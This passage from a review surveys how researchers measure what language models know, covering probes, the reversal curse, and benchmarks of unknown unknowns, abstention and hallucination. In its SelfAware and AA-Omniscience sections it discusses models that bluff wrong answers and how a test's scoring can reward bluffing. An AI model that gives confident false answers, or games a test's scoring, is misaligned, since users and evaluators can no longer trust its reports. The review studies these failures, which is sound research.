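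- prompt-sensitive if P(a | q) > ε for at least one possible question, but P(a | q) < ε for at least one that the evaluator tests

Li and colleagues describe prompt-agnostic knowledge as a form of known knowns and prompt-sensitive knowledge as a form of unknown knowns. Neither definition refers to the model's awareness. They classify everything the model does not know as known unknowns, even if the model answers with total confidence, and leave unknown unknowns undefined because little research covers them.

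The definitions are also hard to apply to a fact that no tested prompt elicits. The fact is prompt-sensitive if some untested wording would elicit it and unknown to the model otherwise, but no finite set of tests can rule out such a wording. Further testing can also change a fact's classification from prompt-agnostic to prompt-sensitive, but not the reverse.

The rarer the successful wordings of a question are, the more wordings an evaluator needs to try. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) looked at questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others with the same meaning. On the median question of this kind, a Gemma model answered correctly in 17% of the wordings and a Llama model in 13%. If each wording has an independent 13% chance of success, an evaluator who tries five has a 50% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, and one who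 tries thirty has a 98% chance.

#### A scale from highly known to unknown

Gekhman and colleagues replace the yes/no division with four grades. They put each question to PaLM 2-S in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they took one answer by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, and sampled sixteen more, for a total of 170 answers per question. The last column shows the accuracy of a fine-tuned version of the model on test questions of each grade. None of these questions were in its training set.

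| Grade | Definition | Example | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but a sampled one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% | 14.1% |
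| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% | 1.8% |

Accuracy falls steadily from the top grade to the bottom, which is good evidence that the scale measures something real. The evidence is particularly strong for the bottom grade, because after fine-tuning the model recalled almost none of the facts graded as unknown. It recalled more of them when the grading used fewer than ten sets of examples.

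WeaklyKnown is the least convincing grade, because a right answer among 160 samples may be luck. If a model answers "journalist" 2% of the time when asked for an unfamiliar person's occupation, it has a 96% chance of giving that answer at least once in 160 tries for Scott McGrew, who is a journalist, even if it has learned nothing about him. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same scale but drops the middle grades, keeping only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. This makes its experiment on learning and forgetting cleaner, but it excludes the facts that a model recalls only some of the time.

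#### Facts that a model completes but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues looked for prompt-sensitive knowledge in much larger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways:

1. **Encoding.** The model receives the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 100 words, and either continues it or answers a question about what comes next. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of eight sampled responses are right on either task.
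2. **Knowledge.** The model receives four questions without the article. Two ask for the fact in the order in which the article gives it and two in the reverse order. The fact counts as known only if the model passes all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. They still missed 11–12% with "thinking", where the model generates intermediate text before it answers. Increasing model size mainly improved encoding. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

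Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four knowledge tests only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). That would look like near-perfect storage with poor recall, even though every test was equally easy. Tests on the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is smaller, but the reported numbers still exaggerate the difference between storage and recall.

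The effect of thinking is better evidence that the encoding test detects stored facts. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Such a large difference would be less likely if models passed the encoding test just by guessing well from context.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. This could be consistent with the results on reworded questions, because they compared the spread of scores under two styles of phrasing. If half the facts became easier in the second style and half harder, the totals could stay the same while many individual facts changed category.

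Reasoning can help a model recall even a single fact, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons. Generating extra tokens gives the network more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as naming other Manchester bands might bring Oasis to mind. However, if the model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. A model may therefore seem not to know a fact because the evaluator chose a poor prompt or settings.

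### Knowledge in the activations

Researchers have also looked for knowledge that a model's ordinary answers don't reveal. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations carry much more information about whether an answer is true than researchers had recognised. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) finds that probes trained to identify the right option do so more often than the model chooses it.

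The most careful version of the claim comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Given a question and some method S of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which S scores the right answer above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

A model's knowledge of a fact is the average of K over all the ways of asking about it. Knowledge is "external" if the method S uses only the model's output probabilities and "internal" if it uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

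In one real example, Gemma 2 9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table compares three ways of scoring six candidate answers: the probability that the model generates the answer, the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to judge it, and the output of a probe.

| Answer | Right? | Generates it | Judges it correct | Probe |
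|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight, so by this measure the model's internal knowledge is perfect, although the model would usually answer "BMW". But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. K doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. It measures whether the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones when comparing them, which is weaker than knowing that a particular answer is true.

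The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

1. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it.
2. A separate language model marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand.
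3. They scored every answer with three external methods and with a linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability.
4. They compared the probe's K with that of the best external method.

The probe outperformed the other methods for all three models on all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to putting 70% of pairs in the right order instead of 50%, for example. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the second-best method, so much of what looks hidden in a model's answers can be found by asking it to check a list of candidates.

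For 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in a thousand samples 95% of the time, so nearly all of these answers must have been extremely unlikely, which limits how much repeated sampling can help. The models' greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing right answers to the samples, it rose to 32.0%.

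These results come from one wording of each question, because testing more was too expensive, and from a prompt that told the model to reply with the answer alone. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that appears hidden may be prompt-sensitive, meaning the right context would bring it out. That could well be true of some of the 9%, since a thousand samples from one prompt are weak evidence of how the model would answer a different prompt.

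### What has the probe learned?

Researchers train a probe on answers they have already labelled right or wrong. The probe may therefore learn the facts from the labels, or learn a cue that tends to accompany true answers. In either case, its success does not show that the model knows the answers.

*Inside-Out* deals well with the worry that a probe could learn the tested facts from its own training data. None of the test questions appeared in the probe's training set. For marriages, the researchers also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test, because learning whom Albert married would reveal whom Victoria married.

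Cues that correlate with correctness are harder to exclude. If the right answers in the training set come from familiar questions and the wrong answers from obscure ones, a probe can succeed by detecting which topics the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by training mainly on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing its right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The probe therefore couldn't use topic familiarity to tell the two apart.

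This introduces another ambiguity, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes for probes in general. In training, the right answer is always the one that the model would give, so the probe may learn to detect the model's most likely answer instead of the true one. But a probe that had learned only this should rank answers about as well as the model's own probabilities do. The *Inside-Out* probe ranked them better, and its top-ranked answer was sometimes one that the model almost never gives.

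A smaller concern is that the probe might favour the way the database writes names, because the missing correct answers came from the database while all the wrong answers they were compared with came from the model. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this.

#### Controls on a logic task

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) test for cues more directly. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%.

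Villuri and colleagues measured each source of information by AUC, the probability that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, with 0.5 for chance. A probe on the activations reached 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training. But the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which requires no probe, reached 0.887. The model scored "yes" above "no" on every problem. When the researchers moved the cut-off between the two answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

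They then removed information from the problems to find out what the probe relied on.

| Input to the model | AUC, all problems | AUC, invalid conclusions with roles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and conclusion | 0.962 | 0.915 |
| Conclusion only | 0.817 | 0.592 |

The probe still did well at identifying valid conclusions when it had no access to the premises. Validity depends on the premises, so the probe must have been using how plausible the conclusion sounded. This cue nearly vanished when the invalid conclusions were grammatical sentences that used the same words in different roles. The probe with access to the premises still scored 0.915, a strong result that plausibility doesn't explain.

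The result was less favourable when models had to write out their own conclusions. For a four-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.818, while a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached 0.947. These models often failed by writing fragments, so many errors were visible in the text.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is convincing for their logic task, where the probe's advantage shrank from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. But it does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, which already compares the probe with output probabilities. K also depends only on how answers to the same question are ranked, so a misplaced cut-off can't lower it. The two studies also use different kinds of question,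 and Villuri and colleagues did not test recall of facts.

#### Privileged access and truth

Another control is to predict whether one model's answer is right from a different model's activations. If these work just as well, the probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes this comparison with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none in mathematics. So a small part of the signal is specific to the model. Because the study looks at whether the model's answer is right, it bears more on a model's awareness of its errors than on answers it never gives.

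A signal can come from the model itself and still not track truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) corrupts activations at different layers and measures how the output changes. False answers that come from strong associations with the subject depend on nearly the same internal steps as correct recall. The activations mainly show whether the model is drawing on something it learned. If the model has learned to associate Australia's capital with Sydney, a probe could classify the error as knowledge. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on true and false statements reworded to look less like a model's training text, and argues that the signal relies on superficial resemblance to that text.

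These controls make it unlikely that probes merely memorise facts, and they show that some of the signal remains without obvious cues. They don't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A linear probe combines activations in whatever way best predicts its labels, and the network may never combine them that way. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and find that the model's answers change accordingly. The safest conclusion from *Inside-Out* is that the activations contain information that could identify the right answer. Whether the model "knows" the answer depends on whether knowledge has to be usable by the model itself.

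### Facts that a model cannot use

A model can also recall a fact on request but fail to apply it in a longer problem. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) proposes a way to locate such failures. It first samples ten answers to a question about each fact, and counts the fact as known if the right answer is the most frequent. It then scores the model's work on a larger problem separately for the final answer and for whether the reasoning contains every fact the problem requires. If a known fact is missing from the reasoning, the model failed to apply it. If every fact is there but the final answer is wrong, the model had access to the knowledge but reasoned incorrectly.

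Anyone who knows that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk also knows which band played its first gig there. Language models can fail to reverse a fact in this way, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

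A model that is trained on "A is B" but fails to produce "B is A" is a hard case for the idea of an unknown known. In epistemic logic, an agent that knows "A is B" also knows "B is A", so on that view the model contains the reversed fact and merely fails to express it. But if the right name is no more probable than a random one, the output holds no trace of the reversed fact. It seems more accurate to say that the model learned to continue one kind of sentence, and that the reversed fact is unknown to it.

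The training method affects how severe the problem is. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which has a different training objective. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact.

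Recent models do much better on real facts, but the failure persists. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the article's order and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and that only recall fails.

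The multiple-choice result has another explanation. If the options include Oasis, the model can start from the name and check whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Thinking could help in the same way, by letting the model list some Manchester bands and check each one. In both cases, the model would find the right answer by searching with the link from band to venue, without having stored a link from venue to band.

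GPT-5's 74% result also doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one direction, because its training text may well have stated many of these Wikipedia facts in both directions. Berglund and colleagues used invented people because this let them control the order, so a fair test of a current model would have to do the same.

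## Known and unknown unknowns in tests of language models

Most tests that use the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" classify questions, not what a particular model knows. Researchers decide in advance which questions are unknown, usually because nobody can answer them, and then check whether the model identifies them as unknown. Identifying such questions is useful, but a model that can do it may still make up an answer whenever it is asked for a birth year it never learned.

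Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced the table to this field as the "Know-Unknow Quadrant". Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, built a larger set of questions on the same idea, and the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* tried to formalize the categories. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained a model to describe its own gaps. The four works use the category names differently.

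| Work | Known unknown | Unknown unknown | Who lacks the answer? | Do the researchers check that the model lacks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | An unanswerable question that the model treats as uncertain | An unanswerable question that the model answers anyway | Everybody | No |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | A question with no definitive answer | Something people neither understand nor are aware of, such as gravity before its discovery | Everybody | No |
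| *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* | Anything that the model, or everybody, does not know | Left undefined | The model or everybody | Required by the definition, but the survey runs no test |
| Sahoo | An exam question made harder with a template | A question stitched together from two fields | The model, by assumption | No |

### Questions that nobody can answer

SelfAware, a question set by Yin and colleagues, has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. For the unanswerable questions, they gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept those that three analysts independently judged unanswerable. Examples include whether we are alone in the universe and what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. The answerable questions come from three existing collections. They used software to pick the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions,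 which makes the two groups harder to separate by topic.

To score a reply, Yin and colleagues compared it, a short stretch at a time, with a list of sentences that express uncertainty. A reply counted as uncertain if any stretch was similar enough to one of them. They then combined the results into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is an uncertain reply to an unanswerable question, and a miss is any other reply to such a question. A false alarm is an uncertain reply to an answerable question.

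GPT-4 scored 75.47%, and two volunteers averaged 84.93%. Each figure comes from a sample of 100 questions, of which only about 31 would be unanswerable if the sample matched the full set. For example, 20 hits and 13 errors would give GPT-4's score, and turning one miss into a hit would raise it to 77.8%. The nine-point gap is therefore weak evidence that people know their limits better than GPT-4 did.

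The volunteers had 30 minutes, or about 18 seconds a question. In that time, a person can see that a question about who won a football match in 1954 has an answer, without knowing who won. SelfAware tests whether a person or a model can tell which questions have answers, but not whether they can tell which of those answers they know.

A model that correctly answers "nobody knows" may not be showing awareness of a gap in knowledge. Encyclopedias say that scientists have found no life beyond Earth and that the question is open. A model that repeats this is recalling a fact about the state of science, which is a known known. Other questions in the set involve no missing fact. One asks whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest sea, which is a matter of taste. Another describes a boy who earns 6 dollars and then 18, and asks how long the money will last if he spends "3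 or 5" a week. A sensible reply is eight weeks or nearly five, but that answer counts as a miss.

The answerable half has the opposite problem, because models seem not to know many of the answers. In Yin and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, and text-ada-001, a much smaller OpenAI model, only 2.48%. Yin and colleagues nonetheless think it plausible that models know these answers, because they trained on Wikipedia, which contains them. If GPT-4 had honestly said "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong, the test would have counted every such reply as a false alarm.

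The effect on the score is large, as three hypothetical models can illustrate. Each takes the full test and matches GPT-4's accuracy on the answerable questions it attempts.

| Behaviour | Hits | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every unanswerable question and bluffs whenever it lacks an answer | 1,032 | 0 | 100% |
| Flags every unanswerable question and admits every gap in its knowledge | 1,032 | about 1,340 | 61% |
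| Says "I don't know" to everything | 1,032 | 2,337 | 47% |

The bluffing model gets a perfect score for self-knowledge despite giving about 1,340 wrong answers, while the honest model scores lower than the real GPT-4. GPT-4 may have known somewhat more than 42.64% of the answers, because a reply counted as right only if it contained the reference answer. But even at 60% accuracy, the honest model would score only 69%.

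Yin and colleagues also found that scores rose with model size, training to follow instructions, and worked examples in the prompt. The examples improved one GPT-3 model's score by 27.96%. They probably showed the model which kinds of question the researchers wanted it to flag, since a few examples can't show a model which facts it has learned.

### Known-Unknown Questions

Amayuelas and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions that have no definitive answer and to explain why. Three workers then voted on each question's type. The resulting dataset, Known-Unknown Questions, contains 3,437 of these questions and 3,447 ordinary ones from the same three collections that SelfAware uses.

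| Type of unknown question | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? | 19.2% |
| Unsolved problem | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | 12.7% |
| Controversial | How do you describe happiness? | 19.7% |
| False assumption | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? | 15.1% |
| Counterfactual | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | 16.5% |
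| Ambiguous | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | 16.8% |

Only questions of the first two types, about a third of the set, have answers that people might one day find out. To answer the Olympics question well, a model has to know and point out that Detroit was never elected host. For the watermelon question, it only has to ask which watermelon is meant.

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.762 on this set. The smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models beat both larger ones, in the chat and plain versions alike, although Amayuelas and colleagues write that bigger models tended to do better. The chat version with 7 billion parameters scored 0.742, the one with 13 billion 0.545 and the one with 70 billion 0.721.

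Fine-tuning had a much bigger effect than model size. It raised the 13-billion-parameter chat model's score from 0.545 to 0.788, above GPT-4's. The model's score on SelfAware also rose, from 0.469 to 0.739, although it had not trained on those questions. Plain models improved after about 256 training examples and chat models after about 512. That is far too few examples to cover what a model has learned about the world, but enough to teach it to recognize questions about the future or about taste. The improvement on SelfAware fits this explanation, since SelfAware contains many of the same types of question. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly less accurate on the ordinary questions.

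The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* makes the distinction that both question sets lack. It separates what a specific model doesn't know from what nobody knows. With ε as a probability threshold, a piece of knowledge is

- model-specific unknown if people know it but P(a | q) < ε for every question q that asks for it and its answer a
- model-agnostic unknown if nobody knows it, so that there are no pairs of question and answer to test

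A model may not know a minor poet's birth year even though it is on record, whereas nobody knows whether there is life on other planets. The model could look up the birth year, but no search will settle the other question. A larger model may also have learned the birth year, in which case it should answer where the smaller one should abstain. The survey distinguishes these two kinds of unknown but still counts both as known unknowns.

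### Questions stitched from two fields

Sahoo is one of the few researchers to study unknown unknowns in language models directly. Sahoo describes them as gaps that an agent doesn't know exist, and looks for them in questions that combine two subjects. Sahoo gave Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, pairs of questions from seven subjects, such as law and physics, and had it combine each pair into one new question, which produced 7,347 questions. One was how Newtonian mechanics and the Outer Space Treaty together determine fault when a satellite collision causes damage.

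The same model then learned to respond with a "Structured Ignorance Certificate", a form with four entries: the missing connection between the subjects, the concepts an answer would require, a search query, and a number from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence that it is ignorant. In training, each certificate earned a reward:

reward = 0.5 × (overlap of the search query with reference concepts) + 0.3 × (number of concepts listed ÷ 3, up to 1) + 0.2 (for a valid form)

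An invalid form received no reward. On 735 new stitched questions, 99.46% of the certificates were valid, and nearly all listed at least four concepts. In a comparison on 100 questions, the overlap with the reference concepts hardly changed after training, rising from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a 0-to-1 scale.

These data don't show that the model lacked the answers. Sahoo doesn't report marking the model's answers to the stitched questions, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it could have answered. The only check was a rating that Qwen3-14B gave each question, while writing it, for how far it was an unknown unknown. Sahoo kept questions rated above 0.4, and the prompt included a sample reply with a rating of 0.8. Of 7,404 attempts, 57 are missing from the final set. Sahoo attributes 53 of those to replies that software couldn't read, so the rating removed at most four questions.

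Qwen3-14B wrote the reference concepts itself when it made the questions, which is another reason for doubt. A model that can list what an answer requires may well be able to give the answer. Another of the stitched questions asks how antibiotic resistance and patent law together affect the long-run supply of antibiotics. Combining two subjects doesn't make the question unanswerable for a model trained on text about both.

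Sahoo also built a classifier to tell three of the categories apart. It measured how much the model's replies differed across five wordings of each question, on the theory that a model is less consistent when it is unsure. The 900 questions got their labels from their source.

| Label | Source | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 57 of 300 |
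| Known unknown | Exam questions made harder with a template | 159 of 300 |
| Unknown unknown | Stitched questions | 188 of 300 |

Overall accuracy was 44.9%, against 33.3% for random guessing, but the classifier may have detected the style of the question. Stitched questions are open-ended, and long replies to an open question vary more in wording than short replies to an exam question, even when the model knows the subject well.

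The theory also fails for confident errors. A model that is highly confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably answer "Sydney" to all five wordings. Its replies barely differ, so by this measure the error looks like a known known. Replies that vary with the wording suggest uncertainty, which is closer to a known unknown if the model can report it.

### Can a model name its own unknown unknown?

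If a certificate is correct, the model knows about the gap, so the gap is a known unknown. This follows from Sahoo's definition and from the proof in epistemic logic that no agent can know a particular case of its own Rumsfeld ignorance. If the certificate is wrong because the model could have answered, there was no gap.

More generously, the certificate could be read as turning an unknown unknown into a known unknown, which would be an achievement. To demonstrate this, a researcher would have to show that the model answers a question wrongly and confidently when asked plainly, then identifies what it was missing when asked for a certificate. Sahoo does not report the first step. In the second, the prompt tells the model to diagnose why the question exceeds its knowledge, so the model doesn't have to discover that it does. All 735 test questions were stitched ones, so the test could not show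 whether a model would also issue certificates for easy questions.

The model could object by entering a low figure on the form for its confidence in its own ignorance. But the reward does not depend on that figure, and Sahoo does not compare it with the model's actual errors, although the paper's title refers to calibration.

The certificates also probably don't identify real gaps. For the question about satellites, the missing connection is given as "Newtonian mechanics and international space law in satellite collision liability", which restates the question. A certificate that identified a real gap would include something that was not in the question, such as the particular rule on fault that the model could not recall.

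After training, Sahoo's classifier gave the model's outputs an average probability of 39% of being unknown unknowns. Sahoo presents the excess over 33% as confirmation that the training worked, but this figure should have fallen if the certificates turned unknown unknowns into known unknowns. The certificates may still prove useful for planning searches, which Sahoo suggests as their main application but has not tested in a complete search system.

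### Tests based on a model's own errors

An older method avoids these problems by recording which questions each model gets wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The estimate comes from a "value head", an extra output added to the network and trained on how often the model's own sampled answers are right. If 20 of 30 answers to a question are right, the estimate should be about 67%, and if a weaker model gets only one of 30 right, its estimate should be about 3%. A confident error can then be defined as a wrong answer to a question with a high P(IK).

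Yin and colleagues object that a value head needs training on particular tasks and may not work well on others. This is a reasonable worry, but SelfAware loses more than it gains by avoiding the training, because its labels don't describe what the model knows. P(IK) does estimate this, although the estimate can be wrong.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, adjust their test to each model in another way. They ask a model to identify whether it can't answer a question because it lacks documents, because the question is unclear, or because the problem is too hard for it. They leave a case out of a model's test if the model can answer it correctly with the question and documents supplied. For each cause, the table gives the share of cases that two of the models identified correctly.

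| | Missing documents | Unclear question | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12% | 97% | 2% |

Both models mostly classified the question as unclear. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the supplied document covers yoga classes in London. The model may ask whether the user means London, when it should look for another document. Unclear questions made up 250 of the 650 cases, so a model that always classified the question as unclear would be right 38% of the time. Llama-3-70B was right 41% of the time, GPT-4o 49%, and the best of the six models 55%.

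These models are now old, but the result shows a limit of the four categories. A model that responds "Do you mean London?" has detected that it can't answer but is wrong about why. The categories cover agents that know they are ignorant and agents that don't, but not agents that misjudge the cause of their ignorance.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that comes closest to counting confident errors in current models. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their 6,000 short questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and every question has a known answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8.

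The model gets no search tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model then marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). For the coke question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Three figures summarise the results:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

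hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures first-order knowledge. The hallucination rate is calculated only on the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. If GPT-4 abstained on a trivia question that it couldn't answer, this would therefore count in its favour, whereas on SelfAware it would count against it.

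The index takes one point off for each wrong answer, so a model could expect a score above zero if it answered only when it was more likely to be right than wrong, and judged this well. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Most models were therefore wrong more often than right when they answered, despite a clear instruction to abstain when unsure. This is good evidence of overconfidence, although some of them may have ignored the instruction.

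The test does not record how confident a model is, so a wrong answer at 55% confidence counts the same as one at 99%. It also does not show whether a model would have been right about the questions it declined, so those questions may include unknown knowns as well as known unknowns.

### Do more capable models abstain better?

Yin and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were better at flagging unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions and found that making models larger helped little. The questions include ones with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Most of the labels thus depend on the question, as in SelfAware, but the range of questions is much wider, which makes the result more convincing than a trend within a few old model families.

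Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which such models get the most training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem has a solution but fail to abstain when it has none. If so, their internal states contain second-order knowledge that they fail to act on. As with hidden answers, though, a signal in the activations doesn't prove that the model can use it.

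Unlike those two studies, AA-Omniscience directly tests whether models abstain when they lack an answer that people have, and its results cover models up to late 2026. The 2025 figures below come from Jackson and colleagues. Artificial Analysis has published later ones, including the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Where the sources give only two of the three measures, the third is calculated from the formulas, so some entries are approximate. "Neither" covers both abstentions and partially correct answers.

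| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Neither | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test, 6,000 questions** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| **Version 1.1, 3,000 questions** | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
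| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

More capable models know more but are not reliably better at abstaining. GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but when it lacked the right answer, it was at least as likely as GPT-5 to give a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.5 and a much lower hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows the same contrast among the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Gemini 4 Carbon.

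The hallucination rate can make progress look smaller than it is, because it ignores the questions that a model gets right. In 2025, 56% of GPT-5's clear answers were wrong, compared with about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon in newer results. These numbers are not a precise trend, because the two tests differ. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores and should, if anything, make the newer figures look worse. Greater knowledge has therefore made answers more trustworthy, even in models that still guess too often.

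A model can reach a hallucination rate near zero by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, along with much that it does, so a low rate is not impressive by itself. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon is not among the top three on the index, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Carbon's result is more useful because it combines a low rate with high accuracy.

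Carbon may still decline some questions it could answer. In the fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model trained to say "I don't know" could have answered roughly one in six of the questions it declined. If the same were true of the 37% of questions in the "neither" column, Carbon could have answered another six in every hundred questions. That would be a small loss in exchange for so few errors, but this test can't show whether the true share is higher.

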